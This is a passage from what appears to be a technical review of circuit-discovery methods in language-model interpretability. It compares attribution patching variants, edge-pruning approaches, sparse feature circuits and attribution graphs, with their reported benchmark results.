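EAP and EAP-IG are both still in use. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, includes them among its stable methods, along with EAP-GP, another attempt to deal with saturation. *EAP-GP* (2025) reports scores of 44% for EAP, 75% for EAP-IG and 83% for EAP-GP on a Country–Capital task with 99.2% of edges removed.

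Integrated gradients don't always help, however. *FlyHack* (2026) tested attribution methods on a model of the fruit fly's visual system in which researchers had measured the effect of every connection. When a patch replaced a connection's value with one from another input, EAP's rank correlations with the true effects were 0.813 and 0.762 in two test settings, compared with 0.638 and 0.118 for integrated gradients. This network is very different from a language model, but few language-model studies have such a complete set of true effects for comparison.

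### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) looked for important components that attribution patching misses. They cared less about unimportant components with high scores, because a researcher can check the top of the list with real patches. An important component near the bottom may never be checked, because the list can be very long. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

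They found two main causes of such misses. The first is saturated attention. Softmax turns a head's query–key match scores into its attention weights. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is higher by 6. The first position's weight is then 0.998, and small changes in the scores barely affect it. If patching a key changes the difference from 6 to −1, the weight falls to 0.27, a drop of 0.73, but the gradient at the clean value predicts a drop of only 0.017.

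The improved method, AtP\*, computes this step exactly. It puts the corrupted query or key into the softmax, finds the actual change in the attention weights, and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less compute than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects may have opposite signs. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. Overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 10% makes it −0.99, and the estimated total falls to 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

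To keep direct and indirect effects from canceling, AtP\* uses GradDrop. It runs one extra backward pass per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's output, and averages the absolute values of the resulting estimates. When the blocked layer carries the indirect effect, that effect can no longer cancel the direct one. GradDrop helps most on single prompts, because cancellation often depends on the exact wording and matters less in an average over many prompts.

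Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the most important components and confirm them by real patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative they tried, including patching components in random order or in groups, and AtP\* improved on it. To check for missed components, they also patch random subsets of the low-ranked ones and use the results to set an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect the ranking missed.

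### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. The coefficients come from a backward pass that treats some parts of the network as constants.

For example, the activation function GELU multiplies its input *x* by a factor Φ(*x*) between 0 and 1. An ordinary gradient accounts for how that factor changes with *x*, but RelP holds the factor at its clean value. It does the same with the scaling factor in layer normalisation, a step that keeps activations to a standard size.

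The saturation example shows why this can help. At *a* = 2, min(1, *a*) equals *a* × 0.5. Holding the 0.5 constant gives a coefficient of 0.5 instead of a gradient of 0, so the estimate is (0 − 2) × 0.5 = −1, which is correct. The estimate is exact here only because the corrupted value is zero. If the corrupted value were 0.5, the estimate would be −0.75 and the true effect would be −0.5.

Like attribution patching, RelP needs two forward passes and one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts. Each cell gives two correlations with the effects measured by activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

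| Activations patched | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP outputs | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.471 → 0.622 |
| Residual stream | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.395 → 0.569 |

RelP's gains were largest for MLP outputs. For attention outputs, the gains were small in most of the eight models, and RelP was slightly worse in GPT-2 small. The correlations were much lower in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, so the GPT-2 results may not carry over to bigger models. RelP also takes more setup, because the user has to choose rules that suit the model's architecture.

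*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) also changes the backward pass, but to find positions that single patches miss. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two positions that hold the same information. Suppressing one position's score moves the attention to the other and leaves the output the same, so the gradient and the effect of a real patch are both close to zero. A better approximation of single patches would therefore still miss both positions.

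Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), flattens the softmax during the backward pass to approximate the effect of suppressing several positions together. It performed well on a benchmark of circuit faithfulness. But it should do badly at predicting the effect of one patch at a time, and it did in the next comparison.

### Correcting the estimates

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ for the change in the activation, *a′* − *a*, the corrected estimate is:

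effect ≈ δ · ∇L(*a*) + ½ δᵀHδ

H, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes. Computing all of H would take far too much computation, but the formula needs only its product with δ, which takes one more backward pass. The correction can still fail where the curve is completely flat. For min(1, *a*) at *a* = 2, the second derivative is zero too, so the estimate stays at 0. A multi-step version divides the patch into equal steps and recomputes both terms at the start of each one. With five steps, it gives −0.8 in this example.

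The table shows errors for attention heads on four of the model and task pairs that Zhang and Wang tested. Each error is an average over the five heads with the largest true effects, given as a percentage of the range of true effects. Compute is measured in backward passes per head. Plain attribution patching and GIM can use a single pass for all heads, so their compute advantage is larger than this column shows.

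| Method | Cost | GPT-2 small, IOI | Gemma-2-2B, facts | Pythia-410M, IOI | Llama-3.1-8B, IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1 | 18.1 | 51.7 | 22.3 | 19.8 |
| GIM | 1 | 54.7 | 77.7 | 34.1 | 30.6 |
| Second-order, one step | 2 | 12.0 | 43.2 | 47.5 | 8.4 |
| Second-order, five steps | 10 | 3.0 | 40.7 | 18.0 | 3.5 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 10 | 3.3 | 40.6 | 17.3 | too slow |

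Unlike EAP-IG, the integrated gradients in the last row follow a separate path for each head. Computing them for an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 days per task on one GPU. The one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 hours on the larger models. It more than doubled the error on Pythia-410M, where the patches were too large for a single step, but taking five steps instead removed most of that increase. On factual questions, every method had an error of at least 40% in Gemma-2-2B.

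Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that fixes for individual parts such as the softmax can't remove it. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated. But they left AtP\* and RelP out of the comparison, so it doesn't show how well those methods would do.

The size of the second-order term can also flag estimates that need correcting. In GPT-2 small, head 4.11 belongs to the hand-made IOI circuit and has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. The correction moved it to 12th. Correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute.

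Another way to correct the estimates is to make a few real patches and use the errors they reveal to adjust the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. Their method, GUIDED-AP, measures a small sample of components exactly, takes the median error and shifts all the unmeasured estimates by that amount. It uses the remaining computing time to check the largest estimates with real patches. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time for checks alone.

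Errors also recur across prompts for the same task. GUIDED-AP learns each component's typical error from earlier prompts, which cut the error in average effects on factual questions by 75% to 79% without any real patches on the new prompts. This learning takes extra computation, but the researchers expect the method to save computation overall within a few thousand prompts. They also caution that accurate estimates for single components do not guarantee a faithful circuit, because a circuit test ablates many components together.

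All these methods depend on the choice of corrupted prompts. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses paraphrases instead. Its method, Spectral Circuit Analysis, computes gradients with respect to the model's weights for several wordings of the same prompt and finds directions the gradients share. It then ranks heads and MLP weight matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. On twelve tasks in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, the rankings were about as good as or better than those from EAP and its variants. However, the method doesn't score edges, and the researchers still used corrupted activations to test the rankings.

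## Learning which edges to keep

ACDC and attribution patching evaluate edges one at a time, but a circuit test ablates thousands at once. Other methods train the whole selection together, so whether they keep an edge depends on which others remain. Subnetwork probing did this for components, and *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) did the same for edges.

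### Edge Pruning

Edge Pruning gives every edge a mask, a number *z* between 0 and 1. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training changes only the masks. Along the edge from component *u* to component *v*, component *v* receives

*z* × (clean output of *u*) + (1 − *z*) × (corrupted output of *u*)

At *z* = 1 the edge is intact, and at *z* = 0 it carries the corrupted value, as a removed edge does in ACDC. The values in between don't correspond to a circuit, but they let the masks vary continuously, so gradient descent can adjust them all at once.

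Learning a mask for every edge takes a lot of memory. Normally the components of a layer all read the same residual stream. With edge masks, each component reads its own mixture of earlier outputs, so the program has to store the output of every earlier component separately.

The masks should end at exactly 0 or 1, but an ordinary sigmoid (a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1) never reaches either value. Edge Pruning therefore adds random noise to a learned parameter, applies a sigmoid, stretches the result to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. For example, a sigmoid value of 0.95 is stretched to 0.95 × 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.04 and then set to 1, while 0.05 is stretched to −0.04 and then set to 0.

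The loss has a term for faithfulness and two for sparsity:

loss = KL + λ₁(*t* − *s*) + λ₂(*t* − *s*)²

KL is the divergence between the full model's output and the masked model's, *s* is the share of edges removed so far, and *t* is the target share. Keeping more edges usually lowers the KL term and raises the others. Training adjusts the masks to lower the loss and λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the penalty grows for as long as *s* is below *t*. In the GPT-2 runs, *t* rose from 0 over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps to a final value as high as 1.1. Since *s* cannot exceed 1, a target above 1 means the penalty keeps favoring the removal of more edges.

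Bhaskar and colleagues found that learning edge masks alone tended to get stuck with too many edges, so they added a mask for each component that can switch off all its outgoing edges together.

Some masks are still between 0 and 1 when training ends. The program averages all the masks and picks a threshold that keeps that share of edges. For example, masks of 1, 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 average 0.6, so the program keeps three of the five edges by setting the threshold between 0.3 and 0.7.

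### From GPT-2 small to 13 billion parameters

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on four tasks in GPT-2 small, using held-out test sentences. On the two simplest tasks, the methods performed similarly unless the circuits were very small. On Greater-Than and a version of IOI with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning found clearly more faithful circuits. Its IOI circuit was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with 2.65 times as many edges.

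The table shows each method's KL divergence and run time on the 30-template task. Each method removed about 96.6% of the edges and ran on one H100 GPU.

| Method | 200 examples | 400 examples | 100,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | too slow |
| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

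Picking one of the two names at random would score 0.69, so ACDC did worse than chance here. Edge Pruning's run time barely changes with dataset size because it takes the same number of training steps regardless. EAP is still far faster on small datasets. The comparison leaves out EAP-IG, which would have been a stronger baseline than plain EAP.

Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers compiled from written programs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that learned masks found much smaller circuits than attribution scores did at every level of task loss. That study masked components instead of edges, and it used a lot of computing because it retuned the settings for each model and task with 32 rounds of eight pruning runs.

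The largest model Bhaskar and colleagues studied was CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges. Its task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They searched for one circuit using prompts that gave instructions and another using prompts that gave three solved examples.

| Edges kept | Number | Accuracy with instructions | Accuracy with examples |
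|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Example circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit came within three percentage points of the full model on its own kind of prompt. The shared edges account for much of the performance in both settings, which suggests that the model uses mostly the same mechanism for both. Each search took about 35 hours on 32 H100 GPUs. The result was still a graph of more than a thousand unlabelled edges, and Bhaskar and colleagues managed to examine only a small part of it by hand.

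### Different runs keep different edges

The masks start from random values, so Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 search with 12 random seeds. The circuits were almost equally faithful, but they did not contain the same edges. Two circuits for the same task typically had an edge overlap between 0.4 and 0.7.

The overlap between circuits depends on the loss. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, reran Edge Pruning on IOI and found that the lowest overlap between two circuits was 0.34. When they replaced KL divergence with a loss that rewards only the right answer, the lowest overlap fell to 0.064, although average accuracy rose slightly, from 97% to 98.7%. KL divergence is stricter because it requires matching the model's probabilities for every token, not just picking the right name, so fewer sets of edges satisfy it.

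They also used a related method, DiscoGP, with an added penalty for reusing edges from an earlier circuit. It produced two IOI circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, with 96 edges in common. Both chose the right name every time with everything else set to zero. An optimised circuit is therefore one set of edges that can do the task, and a different run may find another.

A circuit can also be more fragile than the model it came from. Bhaskar and colleagues removed single edges from their circuits and from the full model. Edges that mattered in the model also mattered in the circuit, but some edges mattered only in the circuit, perhaps because the search had pruned the edges that could back them up. They advise checking any conclusion drawn from a circuit against the full model.

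### Attribution first, pruning second

Bhaskar and colleagues suggested running a fast method such as EAP before Edge Pruning. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) combines the two methods as HAP. HAP uses EAP to score all the edges and discards only those below a low threshold. It then converts the scores into starting values for the masks, which Edge Pruning trains.

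On IOI in GPT-2 small, HAP took 1,579 seconds, 46% less than the 2,921 seconds Edge Pruning took alone. That is about 1.85 times the speed, though Gu and colleagues describe it as 46% faster. The circuits were about equally faithful, with a KL divergence of 0.188 for HAP and 0.190 for Edge Pruning, but HAP's accuracy was slightly lower (0.759 against 0.772).

HAP kept all four S-inhibition heads from the hand-made IOI circuit, while EAP alone lost some of them when limited to an equally small circuit. These heads work together, so each gets a low score by itself, just as no single one was sufficient for IOI in *The price of knowing how a network computes*. A generous first threshold keeps such heads in the search so that joint training can account for their combined effect. But Gu and colleagues compare the heads in HAP's circuit only with those in EAP's, so Edge Pruning alone might also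 have kept all four. They tested one task in one model and did not tune the threshold.

HAP shortens the search but still trains masks on edges. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) masks layers, heads and neurons instead. This method uses between a third and an eleventh of the GPU memory of earlier ones, and it can process Llama 3.1-8B on a single 40-gigabyte GPU. On IOI in GPT-2, it removed 76% of the attention heads, compared with 43% for Edge Pruning, at similar accuracy. However, its KL divergence was higher than Edge Pruning's (0.466 against 0.169). Masks on components also do not show which connections matter.

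### MechRL: one pruning policy for many behaviours

All these methods start again for every new behaviour. Khadka's MechRL instead uses reinforcement learning to train one policy, a neural network that chooses what to remove next, and then applies it to behaviours it was not trained on.

EAP-IG first cuts the graph of GPT-2 small to the 3,000 edges with the highest scores. The policy then works on those candidates:

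- **State:** For each edge, the policy receives 16 numbers, including its EAP-IG score, its rank, and the layers and types of the components it joins. It also receives data on each component, which edges remain, the circuit's current faithfulness and how much of the step budget is left.
- **Actions:** It removes edges in batches of 1, 3, 10 or 30, with up to 150 actions per attempt.
- **Reward:** It gains reward for a smaller circuit and loses reward if faithfulness drops below what all 3,000 candidates achieve together.

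Training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. The twelve training behaviours cover only three tasks, with four variants each of IOI, Greater-Than and the docstring task.

MechRL's policy is an agent in the reinforcement-learning sense: a program that chooses actions for a reward. It decides only which edges to cut. Unlike an investigator agent, it cannot design an experiment or describe what a head does.

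Khadka froze the policy and tested it on seven held-out behaviours, sampling a few circuits for each and keeping the most faithful. Faithfulness was 0.997 for gendered pronouns but only 0.83 to 0.87 for country–capital, multiple choice and two syllogism tasks. A "warm start", meaning 80 more rounds of training on the new behaviour, improved the weaker results. The table gives the number of edges, with faithfulness in brackets for the last two columns.

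| Held-out behaviour | Frozen policy | After warm start | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronoun | 628 | 390 (0.99) | 67 (0.94) |
| Subject–verb agreement | 480 | 440 (0.94) | 163 (0.91) |
| Acronyms | 491 | 445 (0.96) | 103 (0.94) |
| Simple syllogism | 1,175 | 290 (0.92) | 108 (0.93) |
| Opposite syllogism | 779 | 700 (0.94) | 155 (0.92) |
| Country–capital | 753 | 650 (0.89) | 113 (0.72) |
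| Multiple choice | 819 | 700 (0.93) | 217 (0.94) |

To test whether the frozen policy's circuits were necessary, Khadka removed each one from the full model, and faithfulness fell to between −0.05 and 0.04. To test specificity, Khadka measured random circuits of the same size, which scored 0.00. The specificity test is easy to pass, because a few hundred random edges are unlikely to include the right paths. A harder test compared each of the policy's circuits with the same number of top-ranked EAP-IG edges. The policy's circuits were at least as faithful on nine of the ten behaviours (seven held out and three used in training), so the policy adds something to the scores it starts from.

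The policy also seems to have learned something general about pruning. Policies trained from scratch on one held-out behaviour for 200 rounds mostly ended with larger circuits than the warm-started policy had after 80 rounds, with a median size ratio of 1.65.

Khadka acknowledges that this does not yet make MechRL the better tool. ACDC found smaller circuits on nine of the ten behaviours, and the greedy EAP-IG search needs far less compute. The frozen policy uses about 2,500 forward passes per behaviour, compared with 3,400 to 19,940 for ACDC, but a warm start adds about 40,000 and the original training took about 600,000. On the held-out behaviours, the frozen policy used about 4,200 fewer passes per behaviour than ACDC, so it would take nearly 150 new behaviours to offset the original training, and the circuits would be several times larger than ACDC's. The filter also limits which behaviours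 MechRL can cover. Khadka left out induction because its circuit in GPT-2 small needs around 16,000 candidate edges, more than the policy can handle.

### S³martCirc: finding and classifying together

*S³martCirc* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) trains masks that also sort components into two broad roles. The masks apply to attention heads and single MLP neurons, not edges. Each component has three coefficients that should add up to 1: "unimportant", "passthrough" (it mostly moves information along) and "functional" (it transforms information). A component belongs to the circuit if the last two coefficients add up to more than the first.

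After a warm-up that only looks for important components, training alternates between discovery and classification. A discovery step adjusts the coefficients so that the circuit matches the full model's output and gives the right answer. Several classification steps then compare each selected component's input with its output. For every pair of token positions, they measure how similar the two vectors are before and after the component. If the similarity is 0.8 in the input and 0.7 in the output, the relative change is 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, which suggests the component is passthrough. If the similarity falls to 0.1 instead, the relative change is 0.875, which suggests the component is functional. The measure suits heads better than neurons, because a neuron outputs one number per position and the normalisation reduces that number to its sign.

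Zheng and colleagues evaluated circuits by removing them from the model and measuring how far accuracy fell. On three-letter acronyms in GPT-2, removing S³martCirc's circuit lowered accuracy by 97.5%, compared with 54.7% for activation patching, the best of the other methods. But S³martCirc's circuit was also larger, with 60 components on average compared with 35. The result for Qwen 3 1.7B on IOI is more persuasive. Removing about 16 components chosen by S³martCirc lowered accuracy by 100%, while removing 12 chosen by activation patching lowered it by 33%, though activation patching had only one run there. This test shows that the model needs the circuit, but not that the circuit can do the task alone. Removing the circuits found by Edge Pruning, which Zheng and colleagues adapted to components, caused no drop in any model. The adaptation may partly explain this surprisingly poor result.

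Alternating between discovery and classification mattered a great deal. When Zheng and colleagues finished discovery before starting classification, the drop on acronyms shrank from 97.5% to 4.33%. They conclude that knowing a component's role helps to decide whether it is important. But the classification loss falls whenever either role's coefficient rises, so each classification step also reinforces the components already selected, whatever their roles. This could also explain the result, and none of the variants they tested separates the two effects.

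S³martCirc recovered four of the eight heads in the acronym circuit that researchers had found by hand. As Zheng and colleagues expected, it labelled a head that attends to the previous token as passthrough and one that writes the next letter as functional. It gave different labels to heads 8.11 and 10.10, although earlier work had found that each can play the same two parts. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the passthrough and functional roles are coarse and that a component's label can change from task to task.

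## Circuits built from learned features

A head's label can change from task to task because heads and neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that a single one has several unrelated functions. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts.

Two neurons can store three concepts as the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If the first neuron's value is −0.5, the second or third concept could be present, and only the other neuron's value shows which. A circuit of such neurons can be faithful but hard to explain, and ablating one of them may disturb behaviours unrelated to the task. Since 2024, researchers have therefore also built circuits from features, which are directions in a model's activations that a second network learns to identify.

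### Sparse feature circuits

The second network is often a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites an activation vector *x* as a sum:

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*

Each *v* is a fixed direction, and each *f* measures how active that feature is on the current token. The term *b* is the same for every token, and the error term *ε* is what the SAE fails to reproduce. Training penalises the error and the total activity of the features, so most features are zero on any one token.

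Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Each SAE had 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions. The researchers added an error term to each SAE's reconstruction so that the sum exactly equals the original activation. They could then treat every feature and error term as a node in the model's graph without changing what the model computes.

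Attribution patching then scores features the same way it scores attention heads. Its estimates were too low in the earliest layers, so Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten steps. They kept the nodes whose scores passed a threshold, then scored and filtered the edges in a similar way.

On four kinds of subject–verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes reproduced most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 neurons to reproduce half of it. The comparison gives features an advantage, because each error node counts as one node but is a whole vector containing everything the SAE missed, which was 1% to 15% of the variance. The feature circuits did much worse without the error nodes in the residual stream.

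The researchers raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained, so that the circuit would be small enough to read. The task was to continue sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" rather than "do". One path in the circuit detects whether the subject is singular and promotes matching verbs. Another carries that information past the end of "that the managers like". The explanation is clear, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, so most of the behaviour remains unexplained.

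### SHIFT: removing features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also used a circuit to change what a classifier relies on. In their method, SHIFT, a person inspects the features in the circuit and ablates those unrelated to the intended task.

The classifier, built on Pythia-70M, had to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the labels as well as profession did. For each of the circuit's 67 features, the researchers looked at the text that activated it most and the tokens it affected most. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote words associated with women, and set all 55 to zero.

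The table gives accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50%. The worst group is the one with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
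| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons ablated, chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features ablated, chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, without using any balanced data. The researchers tried the same procedure with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used balanced data to choose the neurons, the procedure worked much less well than with learned features.

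This is good evidence that features can be more useful than neurons for a practical edit. It is weaker evidence that SHIFT finds problems nobody suspects, because the researchers who judged the features had also set up the experiment and knew that gender was the unwanted signal.

### Attribution graphs

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that SAE features are hard to trace through an MLP layer because each feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. They used transcoders instead. An SAE reproduces the activation it receives, while a transcoder takes an MLP layer's input and predicts the layer's output, so it can stand in for the layer.

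Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic extended this approach in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In their cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Replacing a model's MLP layers with these features gives a "replacement model". The largest one built for an 18-layer model had 10 million features. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts, which included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

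To study one prompt, the researchers add error nodes to the replacement model to make up the difference between its activations and the original model's. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at the original model's values. The output then matches the original exactly, but only because of the added errors, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work the same way.

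With these parts frozen, features affect each other linearly. The strength of the edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activity times a fixed weight, and a feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. Each attribution graph shows these edges for a single prompt.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune by influence. They rescale the sizes of each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, then calculate a node's influence by summing the strengths of all its paths to the output. For example, suppose the output gets 60% of its input from feature B and 10% directly from feature A, and B gets half its input from A. The influence of A is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4.

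The next table shows how pruning affects the graph for one acronym prompt. Completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or pruned nodes.

| Pruning threshold | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Finally, a person labels the remaining features and groups similar ones into "supernodes". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin.

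The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested this path in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the "say a capital" features largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

Some of these tests are stronger than others. The patching method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so effects on features before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. In a broader check, Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature. Predictions were reasonably good one layer after a change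 but much worse many layers later.

A graph can show in detail how a model does addition. For 36 + 59, one path works out the last digit, others estimate the size of the sum, and together they produce 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected if the model had added 6 to 6.

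Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from these successes. Error nodes are one reason for the failures. When a prompt with scrambled spelling asked for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The graphs also omit inactive features, even when the answer depends on those features being suppressed.

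### Attention and token positions

Freezing attention also means the graph shows what information a head moved but not why it attended to that position. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph connects the first "Sally" directly to the answer and omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly filled this gap. Before the softmax, an attention score is a product of a query vector and a key vector. Writing both vectors as sums of features splits the score into one term for each pair of features. In the Aunt Sally example, an important key-side feature represented the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed it from the keys of the relevant heads, the model named generic aunts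 instead. The method uses SAEs on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the steps through MLP layers are no longer linear and may be harder to interpret.

An attribution graph covers one prompt, so it can treat the same feature at two positions as two nodes. ACDC and EAP usually merge positions so that they can combine many prompts. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) identifies two errors this causes. First, if an edge scores +100 at one position and −95 at another, the scores sum to 5 and an important edge looks negligible. Second, an edge that scores 15 at each of ten positions totals 150 and outranks one that scores 100 at a single crucial position.

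Position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP) scores each edge separately at each position and adds edges for attention between positions. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 small, preventing scores from cancelling across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using different samples of the data changed only 3.9%. On the Greater-Than task, PEAP's circuits matched the faithfulness of ordinary edge attribution patching (EAP) circuits while using orders of magnitude fewer edges.

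Prompts of different lengths need a schema that divides each into labelled spans, so that "war" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and applied the schemas, the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from human schemas, provided it was given a gradient-based list of the important tokens. Without that list, it put all four digits of the starting year in one span, although the Greater-Than task depends on the last two. All prompts must have the same spans in the same order, so the method suits structured tasks better than ordinary text.

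### Training a model to have small circuits

Researchers use SAEs and transcoders to untangle a model after training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, instead trains models whose circuits are small from the start. After each step, the training code sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and is less able to mix concepts.

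The researchers compared sparse and dense models with the same loss on Python code. Across 20 simple coding tasks, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than the dense models'. One circuit, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects quotation marks, and another distinguishes double from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the string.

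Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, which should dilute the signal in a long list. For example, two brackets would give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40. The researchers used the circuit to predict that the full model would wrongly close long nested lists with one bracket. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. Predicting a failure is a stronger test of the circuit than reproducing known behaviour.

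*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models seemed individually explainable, far more than in dense models.

The drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability. Some of their nodes are still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* therefore also tests "bridges", which translate activations between a sparse model and an ordinary dense one. Changing the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and translating the change made the dense model more likely to write a single quote. These models had four layers, so it is unclear whether bridges would work for large ones.

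### Automating the reading of attribution graphs

Reading a full attribution graph by hand can take one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) used fixed rules to group features by how they respond to a few test prompts about a chosen concept. These groups beat both random groups and groups matched for influence across 44,596 interventions on Gemma-2-2B that swapped one entity for another.

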